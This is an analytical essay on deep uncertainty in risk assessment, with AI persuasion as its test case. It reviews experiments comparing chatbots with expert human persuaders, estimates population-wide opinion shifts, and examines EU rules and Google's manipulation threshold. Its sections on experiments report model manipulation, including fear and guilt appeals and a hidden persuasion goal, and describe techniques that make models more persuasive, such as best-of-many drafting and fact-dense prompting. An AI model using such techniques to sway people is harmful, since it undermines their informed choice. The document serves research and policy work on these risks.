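# Deep uncertainty and probabilistic risk assessment for new harms from AI, with limits on AI persuasion as the test case

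## Risk, uncertainty and the decision to limit AI persuasion

Risk assessment means estimating what harm an activity could do and how likely that harm is. Insurers do this for house fires and engineers do it for dams and reactors, usually with at least some data from past cases. A new technology may have no past cases, and some analysts argue that nobody should then assign probabilities to its harms. They would instead choose policies that hold up across many possible futures. Others reply that choosing any policy implies a view of how likely the harm is, so analysts may as well state that view. Intermediate methods use a range of probabilities or measure the strength of the evidence separately from the probability.

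AI persuasion is a useful test of these positions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can argue for a candidate, a product or a medical treatment in very many conversations at once. Governments and developers could limit how persuasive these systems become, but people who benefit from a good argument would lose some of that benefit. Researchers have measured how much one conversation with a model shifts opinion, but the lasting effect on a whole population is much harder to establish.

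### Risk and uncertainty in Knight and Keynes

Most of this debate relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) attributed entrepreneurs' profits in competitive markets to a particular kind of ignorance about the future. To isolate that ignorance, he distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability.

Knight used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, and "uncertainty" for situations where they don't. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die, without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a fire from first principles, but can count how many buildings of a given type burned in past years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither. His situation is so unlike any other that he has no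 group of similar cases to count, so he works through the figures he has and makes an estimate. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when nobody can assign a well-founded probability to an outcome.

The difference mattered to him because it determines whether losses can be pooled. Some bottles burst whenever a firm makes champagne, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the producer treats the breakage as a fixed cost and passes it on to customers. Fire insurance pools losses for building owners who could not absorb one alone. The manufacturer's decision about the factory can't be pooled this way, so somebody has to bear the uncertainty. A society that allows unrestricted AI persuasion in its public debate is closer to the manufacturer's position than to the champagne producer's.

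Knight's text is less absolute than its reputation suggests. He allowed that there are "all gradations" between a well-sorted group of fire hazards and a wholly unique judgement, and that a loose enough notion of similarity will always yield some class of comparable cases. He also insisted that businessmen do form probabilities in unique situations, estimate how far to trust them, and act on both estimates. When only a single case is at issue, Knight wrote, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, since the person turns his opinion into a proportion and treats it like any other probability. He added that sensible people rarely see a decision as isolated, because their errors over many decisions partly cancel, but he made an exception for decisions that put a whole fortune or a life at stake. A one-off choice about a large social harm looks much like that exception,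 so Knight is hard to cite in support of dropping probabilities there.

Sixteen years later, Keynes (1937) made a similar point in *The General Theory of Employment*. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in the relevant sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. On these matters, he wrote, "We simply do not know." In the next sentence, which receives less attention, he added that because people must act, they behave as if they had multiplied each prospective advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results. He was describing how people cope, and he went on to accuse classical economics of being one of the polite techniques that hide how little anyone knows.

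Both men describe a person who lacks a sound basis for a number but acts as though she had one. An online essay, *Risk and uncertainty*, goes further and rejects the sharp line between risk and uncertainty. It points out that somebody may have swapped or worn down a supposedly fair die, and that a new virus still resembles earlier viruses in some respects. On this view, probabilities differ only in how good their basis is. That fits Knight's remark about gradations, but it leaves open whether a probability with a very weak basis is still worth using.

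### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts later needed a term for problems in which the probabilities were only part of the difficulty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research organisation RAND on planning decades ahead, supplied the standard definition. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

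- the model, meaning how the main forces at work affect one another;
- the probabilities of the key variables in that model;
- the value to place on the different outcomes.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current introduction to the field, keeps all three parts and names "experts or stakeholders" as the people who may disagree. Including disagreement is a departure from Knight. Even if two experts are each confident in a probability, the situation is deeply uncertain if their numbers are far apart and neither can convince the other.

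AI persuasion can meet every condition for deep uncertainty. One analyst may model each conversation as having a small effect on opinion that fades within weeks. Another may expect the effects to build as persuaded people persuade their friends, and a third may expect rival campaigns with the same tools to cancel each other out. Even analysts who share a model may disagree about how fast the effects fade or how many people will discuss politics with a chatbot.

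The decision to limit AI persuasion also depends on values, because persuasion is often good for the person persuaded. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind post on its research, distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. A limit on persuasive ability itself may restrict both. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether reducing manipulation justifies restricting rational persuasion too.

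### Randomness and ignorance

Risk analysts draw another distinction that is easy to confuse with Knight's. They call uncertainty "aleatory" when it comes from randomness and "epistemic" when it comes from lack of knowledge. In the usual account, which *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) follows, aleatory uncertainty remains even under perfect knowledge of the system. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty and may improve the estimate of how outcomes are distributed, but it doesn't remove the random variation in those outcomes.

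Persuasion involves uncertainty from both chance and ignorance. The same message may persuade one reader but not her neighbour for reasons that look like chance, and much of that variation averages out across a large population. We also do not know whether the average reader still holds the new opinion two years later, though a long enough study could in principle reduce that uncertainty.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty depends partly on who draws it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and as aleatory if she does not. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts), a review from a machine-learning conference, gives the example of a chatbot that is unsure how to answer a question. Its uncertainty is irreducible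 given the conversation so far, but a follow-up question might remove it. Similarly, a regulator's uncertainty about lasting effects is reducible if she can wait for a long study, but for practical purposes fixed if she must decide this year.

Knight's example was an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn holds both colours, while another knows that it holds three red balls for every black one. If the first man has to bet, he must act as if the chances were even, while the second will put the chance of red at 75 per cent. Knight thought that only the second man had a real probability, because it rested on something indeterminate in the draw, while the first man's rested on ignorance. Bayesians, who revise probabilities as evidence arrives, reject that distinction. *It's all in your head* (2026) presents their view that a probability always expresses a rational degree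 of belief, whether the doubt comes from chance or from missing information. On this view, both men have a real probability, and the second is better informed.

Ignorance and Knightian uncertainty are therefore different. If someone tosses a fair coin and covers it, the result is already fixed, but an onlooker who can't see it has an excellent basis for giving heads a probability of one half. If the coin has an unknown bias, the next toss is still random, but the onlooker has no well-founded probability for it. To show that persuasion is a case of Knightian uncertainty, one must show that researchers' ignorance of its long-run effects leaves them no sound basis for a probability.

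### Credence, expected loss and capability thresholds

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. A prior distribution is the set of credences a person assigns to all the possibilities before seeing new evidence, which add up to 1. For example, someone might assign 0.8 to "the harm stays small" and 0.2 to "the harm grows large".

To calculate expected loss, an analyst multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. A one-in-ten chance of losing 50 and a nine-in-ten chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of 5. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, note that the EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but they doubt that analysts can always supply the probability. General-purpose systems have so many uses that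 analysts can foresee a particular misuse, such as writing malicious software, and still have no clear way to estimate its probability before large-scale release.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or withholds release. It shifts attention from the likelihood of harm to the model's abilities, which testers can examine in advance. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities those paths require. Its threshold for manipulation, which Google labels exploratory, applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm usually means harm weighted by its probability, so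 a threshold may rest on a judgement of likelihood even if it includes no number.

### Why persuasion is a hard case

The harm from AI persuasion is spread across many people. Zanotti and colleagues borrow a scheme from disaster planning that splits risk into the hazard, the number of people exposed to it and their vulnerability. Systems that recommend content on large platforms may score low on hazard and vulnerability and still be high-risk, because so many people use them. Persuasive chatbots plausibly fit the same pattern. In an electorate of 50 million, a shift of one percentage point is half a million people, and it could happen without any of them suffering anything they would report as an injury.

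The effect can also build up slowly. Google describes its manipulation threshold in terms of change "over the course of interactions", so a test of one message may miss the effect. Google also cites the lower speed of these harms and the prospect of social defences as reasons against security measures that would seriously hamper innovation, but this reasoning works only if people notice the change in time.

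A gradual shift in opinion also has no single step to block. A group that wants to use a chemical weapon has to obtain materials, make the agent and deliver it, and preventing any one of these may stop the attack. A shift in opinion happens over many conversations, each of which may be lawful and harmless, and removing even a thousand of them changes very little.

Finally, there is no record of past disasters of this kind from which to estimate a rate. Google allows the historical incidence and severity of related events to count when it judges how much risk remains after safeguards, but there is hardly any such history for a lasting, population-wide shift caused by AI. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, since opinions change for many reasons and a slow effect would be hard to attribute. Laboratory work fills only part of the gap. King describes the changes in thought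 and behaviour as subtle and dependent on topic, culture and context, and cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. She also reports that success at manipulation in one domain did not predict success in another. The cases are too unlike one another to make a good group, which is the difficulty Knight described.

### A regulator with three options

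In a simplified hypothetical example, a regulator must choose a rule for persuasive AI, and the world is in one of two states. Without a limit, AI persuasion would lastingly shift population opinion by less than one percentage point in the contained state and by at least one point in the spreading state. Because the states are defined by what would happen without a limit, her choice affects the losses but not which state the world is in.

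She can impose no limit, which means free release; a conditional limit, which requires safeguards once a model passes a tested threshold; or a strict cap, which holds persuasive ability below that of expert humans. The losses are in invented units, and the worst result is a loss of 100.

| Option | Loss if contained | Loss if spreading |
|---|---:|---:|
| No limit | 0 | 100 |
| Conditional limit | 6 | 40 |
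| Strict cap | 25 | 25 |

The conditional limit has a loss of 6 even when the danger is small, because developers must pay for tests and safeguards. The loss is 40 in the spreading state because some harmful persuasion gets through. The strict cap stops the harm, but its loss is 25 in both columns because people miss out on useful persuasion in either state, such as a convincing case for taking a medicine.

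The table greatly simplifies the decision. Real shifts in opinion vary continuously, and a shift of 0.9 points differs little from one of 1.1. The table also excludes disputes about values by treating the losses as agreed, and it reduces disputes about the model to a choice between two states, so only the probability is left open.

That is still enough to block an easy answer. No limit is best in the contained state and the strict cap is best in the spreading state, while the conditional limit is never best but avoids the largest loss. Let *p* be the regulator's credence in "spreading". The expected loss of any option is then:

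(1 − *p*) × loss if contained + *p* × loss if spreading

When *p* is 0.05, the expected loss is 5 with no limit, 7.7 with the conditional limit and 25 with the strict cap, so having no limit is best. When *p* is 0.2, the losses are 20, 12.8 and 25, and the conditional limit is best. When *p* is 0.7, they are 70, 29.8 and 25, and the strict cap is best. Reasonable people could hold any of these credences, and each would lead them to a different policy.

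If the regulator puts a probability on "spreading", she has to say where the number comes from, and she has no die to calculate it from or table of past cases to count. Without a probability, she still has to act, because there is no limit for as long as she delays. She would need some other rule for choosing among the three rows, and a reason to trust that rule more than a poorly founded probability.

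## What experiments show about AI persuasion and what they leave unknown

Nobody has directly tested whether AI persuasion would cause the lasting one-point shift that matters to the regulator. In a typical experiment, researchers ask participants how much they agree with a statement, randomly assign some to a persuasive conversation with a chatbot and the rest to a neutral one, and then ask again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups afterwards, in percentage points.

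### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with increasingly skilled people over 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

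The weakest human group was a random sample of online workers. A second group had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The researchers also hired professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
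|---|---:|---:|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which is within the margin of error.

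The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

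The slowdown changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. It does suggest that a developer could reduce a model's persuasiveness to expert human level in text chat without retraining the model.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

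### Opinions and actions

People may change their opinions without changing their behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they visited a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

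The setups that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between a setup's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Instructing the AI to supply information worked well for changing opinions but ranked last of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

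This complicates any rule that defines harm by shifts in opinion, as the regulator's example does. An AI could change few minds and still affect an election by getting one side's supporters to act. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, so the result may not carry over to voting.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Regulators could forecast a model's persuasiveness from the computing power used to train it if persuasiveness simply rose with model size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this relationship in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using 19 models and 76,977 participants. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.59 points to the persuasive effect. On that trend, a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the largest models of the time would gain only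 about three points.

Some other choices mattered more than model size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in size but refined differently after initial training, differed by 3.5 points. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but giving it personal details about the participant added less than half a point. The researchers also had models draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, at least level with a far larger version of GPT-4o. A limit based on size would therefore miss small models tuned to persuade.

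In the same experiments, a conversation was also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that written arguments GPT-4 had tailored to people's profiles moved their opinions no more than a neutral text did.

Researchers have also compared chatbots with political campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models of the time were about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On college tuition for undocumented immigrants, the models raised the share of supporters by an average of 20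 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. These figures are changes in the share of people in favour, so they aren't comparable with average changes on a 0 to 100 scale. Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Instructing models to use information had been the best strategy in the 2025 experiments, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. A safety test that uses only one prompt may therefore badly underestimate what a model can do with a different one.

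### Manipulation on different topics

Most of these experiments concern British or American politics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies on public policy, investments and dietary supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It is the basis for King's remark that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

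Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to it when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. A comparison group read a set of one-sided information cards. The AI was most successful on investments, less on policy and least on health. In one of the health comparisons, the AI without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

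The model used manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of its policy responses when instructed to and in 9 per cent when it was not, but the two versions were often equally effective at changing people's beliefs and behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate their effect.

The ranking of topics is uncertain. Akbulut and colleagues note that the health cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, which may have made the AI look weak by comparison. The comparison group also saw one-sided material, so the results can't be converted into the percentage-point effects reported in the other experiments. But they do show that a regulator can't assume a number from one topic and country holds elsewhere.

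### A chain from one conversation to a population

To get from a laboratory result to a lasting shift in a whole population, one can multiply it by four further quantities:

lasting shift = laboratory effect × share of people exposed × laboratory-to-field discount × share of the effect that persists × share that rival messages do not cancel

The laboratory effect of 12.9 points is the sum of the 4.7 points that random laypeople achieved and the AI's lead of 8.2. The other ranges are rough initial guesses.

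| Link | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of people exposed | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory-to-field discount | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of the effect that persists | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Share not cancelled by rival messages | 0.1 | 1 |

The lasting shift is about 0.00013 points if every link takes its low value and about 3.9 points if every link takes its high value, a 30,000-fold difference. If a point means one voter in a hundred changing sides, the range in an electorate of 50 million is from 65 people to 1.9 million. That range includes both of the regulator's states, contained and spreading.

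### Exposure and cost

Reaching people may be the hardest part of mass persuasion. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers focus too much on how persuasive a message is per person, when its total impact also depends on how many people it reaches.

Few people respond when a campaign has to start the conversation. Before a 2026 judicial election, a group backing one candidate used an AI system to text more than 1.1 million Wisconsin voters. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 1 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at another texting firm gave a similar rate, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. Chen and colleagues advertised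 a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, again about 1 per cent.

Many more people already use chatbots by choice. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13 per cent of American adults get news from them. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) found that 15 per cent of registered voters polled planned to seek political information from them. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 per cent of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so at most 44 per cent do. But using a chatbot for news exposes people to a persuasion campaign only if whoever controls the model has made it take a side.

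Cost also limits AI persuasion. Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. They calculated the chatbot figure by dividing the cost of one conversation, $2.39 to $3.68, by an assumed lasting effect of five percentage points. The chatbot's price advantage depends almost entirely on their assumption that advertisements keep only 1 per cent of their laboratory effect, while chatbots keep all of theirs. If advertisements kept 14 per cent, the median estimate of the experts they consulted, the cost per persuaded voter would drop to about $7.

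The researchers estimated that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would win 57,000 votes. They judged that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but expected this to change as models improved and more people used them. Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with technology, also has doubts. She told NPR that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

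### From the laboratory to the field

People in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, unlike most voters. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's laboratory effect would remain when it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent, but answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. These are guesses about videos, and nobody has measured how much of a chatbot's laboratory effect remains outside the laboratory. Someone who has chosen to talk to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. But judging from the transcripts, people who came through the Meta advertisements seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than the paid participants.

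A chatbot may also be less persuasive when people know it has been told to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a notice disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and practices cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3. A notice disclosing only that the source was an AI made no such difference. In *Just the Facts* (2026), where an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, a warning that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. The results may differ because of the subject matter or because the first notice was more detailed. How much weaker AI persuasion is in real campaigns than in experiments could therefore depend partly on what the law makes campaigns disclose.

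### How long the effect lasts

Persistence is the best-measured link. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the shift on their immigration scale remained after five weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no fading over two weeks, but it had only about fifty participants.

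The longest follow-up gives a much lower figure. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, and 2,782 rated the policies again five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also become undetectable after four and a half months.

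This is evidence against a large lasting effect from one conversation, but people use chatbots repeatedly. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that researchers on partisan media generally accept both that effects fade after a single exposure and that repeated exposures add up. If someone had a persuasive conversation every month, each one added 12.9 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survived until the next, the shift would settle at 8.6 points just before each new conversation. That figure is probably too high, since people who already agree have less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

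### Rival messages

No one has measured the final link. Experiments normally present one side of an argument, but voters hear several. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot promoting one side or the other. If both sides in a real election had equally good chatbots and reached the same number of people, much of the effect might cancel out. David Rand, one of the researchers, told 404 Media (*Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*) that political scientists tend to think people's opinions are very hard to change.

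Rival campaigns can cancel each other out only if they have similar access to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a company supplying AI to both sides could favor one by deciding which positions its models will argue for. They also raise the possibility that AI persuasion replaces other persuasion, in which case the net effect depends on what people would otherwise have heard. Nobody knows how often AI replaces other persuasion.

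### The range after measurement

The measurements justify replacing two of the guesses, those for persistence and exposure. At the follow-up, the remaining effect was an estimated 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3 to 26 per cent of the original 12.9. Exposure now has two cases, one in which a campaign has to start the conversation and one in which a chatbot that people already use takes a side. The ranges for the laboratory-to-field discount and for rival messages do not change.

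| Route to the public | Share exposed | Lowest lasting shift (points) | Highest lasting shift (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Campaign starts the conversation | 1% | 0.00004 | 0.03 |
| Familiar chatbot takes a side | 13–44% | 0.0005 | 1.5 |

Even on the most generous assumptions, the estimated shift from campaigns now stays far below one point. On the same assumptions, the estimate for familiar chatbots can still slightly exceed one point. If 1.9 points of the effect remain, which is the best estimate, one conversation could shift the population by a full point only if more than half of all people had it, the effect were as large outside the experiments as in them, and rival persuasion cancelled none of it. The ranges are narrower than before, but the highest value is still about 800 times the lowest for campaigns and 2,800 times the lowest for familiar chatbots.

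Multiplying the links treats them as independent, but the people who talk to chatbots most may also be the easiest or the hardest to persuade. If the exposed group were twice as persuadable as the average participant, the product would be half the true figure. The calculation also counts only one conversation per person and ignores persuaded people who go on to persuade their friends. Because of either omission, the true shift could be larger than the table allows.

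The extremes also require every link to be at the same end of its range, which seems unlikely. Estimating how unlikely requires a probability for each value, and the experiments provide almost no such probabilities for the field discount or for rival messages. Analysts who reject such probabilities can still search the ranges for combinations of values that produce a shift of more than one point.

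## How current rules limit AI persuasion

European law, a voluntary European code and the safety policies of several AI developers already restrict AI persuasion or commit companies to watch for it. None requires a numerical estimate of how likely AI is to shift a population's opinions. The code comes closest because it requires an estimate of probability, but it accepts one in words.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

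Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in *Prohibited AI practices* on the legal website RGPD, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must be intended to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be "reasonably likely" to cause, significant harm. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system breaks the ban only if it meets all these conditions.

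Deciding whether harm is "reasonably likely" means judging its probability, but a court can do that by looking at one system and the people who used it, without estimating how often AI manipulation succeeds in general. If the harm has already happened, the court does not have to consider likelihood. The Act's general definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, refers to probability, but the test does not use that definition.

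The ban also does not require proof that a human planned to deceive. According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, it is enough for the system to deploy the techniques. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

That exclusion probably covers much of the persuasion that researchers have measured, since success was associated more with factual claims than with appeals to fear or guilt. A chatbot that persuades people with a long list of accurate facts for one side uses no banned technique. One that invents facts is a better target for enforcement, but few of the people it deceives would notice and complain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says a regulator would also need a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. If half a million voters each changed their minds after an ordinary conversation, the regulator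 would struggle to show that link for any one of them.

The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections. European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a civil-society group, objects that intent is hard to prove for a system with many uses, so the rule may miss tools for political microtargeting. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

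### Probability in words

The Act places separate duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a code drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary but adequate for showing compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

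The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The chapter defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or individually tailored messages to strategically distort how large populations, or a few people with important decisions to make, think or act. This is much broader than the ban, because it explicitly includes persuasion, covers whole populations, and singles out influence over many turns of conversation that people cannot reasonably detect.

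Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. They may use numbers, words or both. The chapter's examples are a score such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damages in euros.

A company could therefore rate a lasting shift in public opinion as unlikely but high-impact and stop there. In the regulator's example, credences of 0.05 and 0.2 could both pass as "unlikely", yet no limit is the better choice at 0.05 and the conditional limit is better at 0.2. A single score loses even more information, because "moderate" could describe a probable small harm or an improbable large one. The measure also does not assign numbers to its example words, so two companies can mean different things by the same word.

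There is still a reasonable case for allowing risk tiers to be defined in words. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss common risk tiers for advanced AI. They favoured quantitative tiers, as in nuclear safety and aviation, because numbers make clear how a dangerous ability relates to expected harm. Where quantitative methods fail, they recommended systematic qualitative modelling. Persuasion seems to be such a case for now, because two of the steps between one conversation and an effect on a population remain unmeasured.

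Even a verbal estimate is more than developers usually provide. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies typically compare a model's test results with a capability threshold without estimating the risk itself. Signatories to the Code are also expected to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give it as a range of dates or as a probability distribution.

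### Tiers and a safety margin

Measure 4.1 of the Code covers how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's current level. Signatories may use another criterion if tiers do not suit a risk, but only for risks outside the list of four. Manipulation is on that list, so the Code requires tiers for it.

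The experiments show that a model's ability to persuade is fairly easy to measure. A company could set a tier at a persuasive effect of, say, 12 points in a standard conversation. It would then have to add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that its tests missed some of the model's ability or that the model improves after testing. Under the Code, the company decides how large the margin is.

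The published experiments suggest that the margin should be large. Telling models to rely on facts raised their average effect by 2.3 points, and having a small model draft many replies and send the best one added about 3. If a company's tests missed both techniques and the two gains added up, its result would be about 5 points too low. The company would have to act on a measured effect of 7 points to be confident of catching a true effect of 12. The tournament-selected laypeople achieved roughly 7 points, so a tier with a margin this large could restrict models that persuade no better than they did.

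This margin allows for mistakes about the model's ability, but most of the uncertainty about persuasion concerns the link between that ability and harm. Companies cannot ignore this uncertainty, because under the Code they must also justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable. A company that chose 12 points would have to explain why it did not choose 6 or 20, and it probably could not do that without some view of how likely a given ability is to cause harm.

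The company also sets, in advance, the level of risk it considers acceptable, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. If a model's risk exceeds that level, under Measure 4.2 the company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, which may mean holding back, restricting or recalling the model.

One of the Code's recitals invokes the precautionary principle for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". Persuasion fits that description well. The recital's only specific instruction is to consider trends in adoption and research when identifying risks, and it does not explain how precaution should change a risk tier or a safety margin.

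Data from real use could eventually replace some of the guesswork. The Code requires companies to monitor models after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Commission's AI Office discussed in July 2026 how information from this monitoring could complement tests before release. Records of real conversations would show how many people discuss politics with a model and whether its answers favor one side, but not what those people believe a year later.

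### Google's exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). As of late July 2026, the latest version on its website was 3.1, from April.

The manipulation threshold depends on "additional expected harm", with "additional" defined in a footnote as compared with a world without generative AI. To apply the threshold literally, Google would have to estimate the probability and size of the harm with AI and without it, and then decide whether the difference was severe. The threshold gives no figure for any of these, and Google labels it exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is new.

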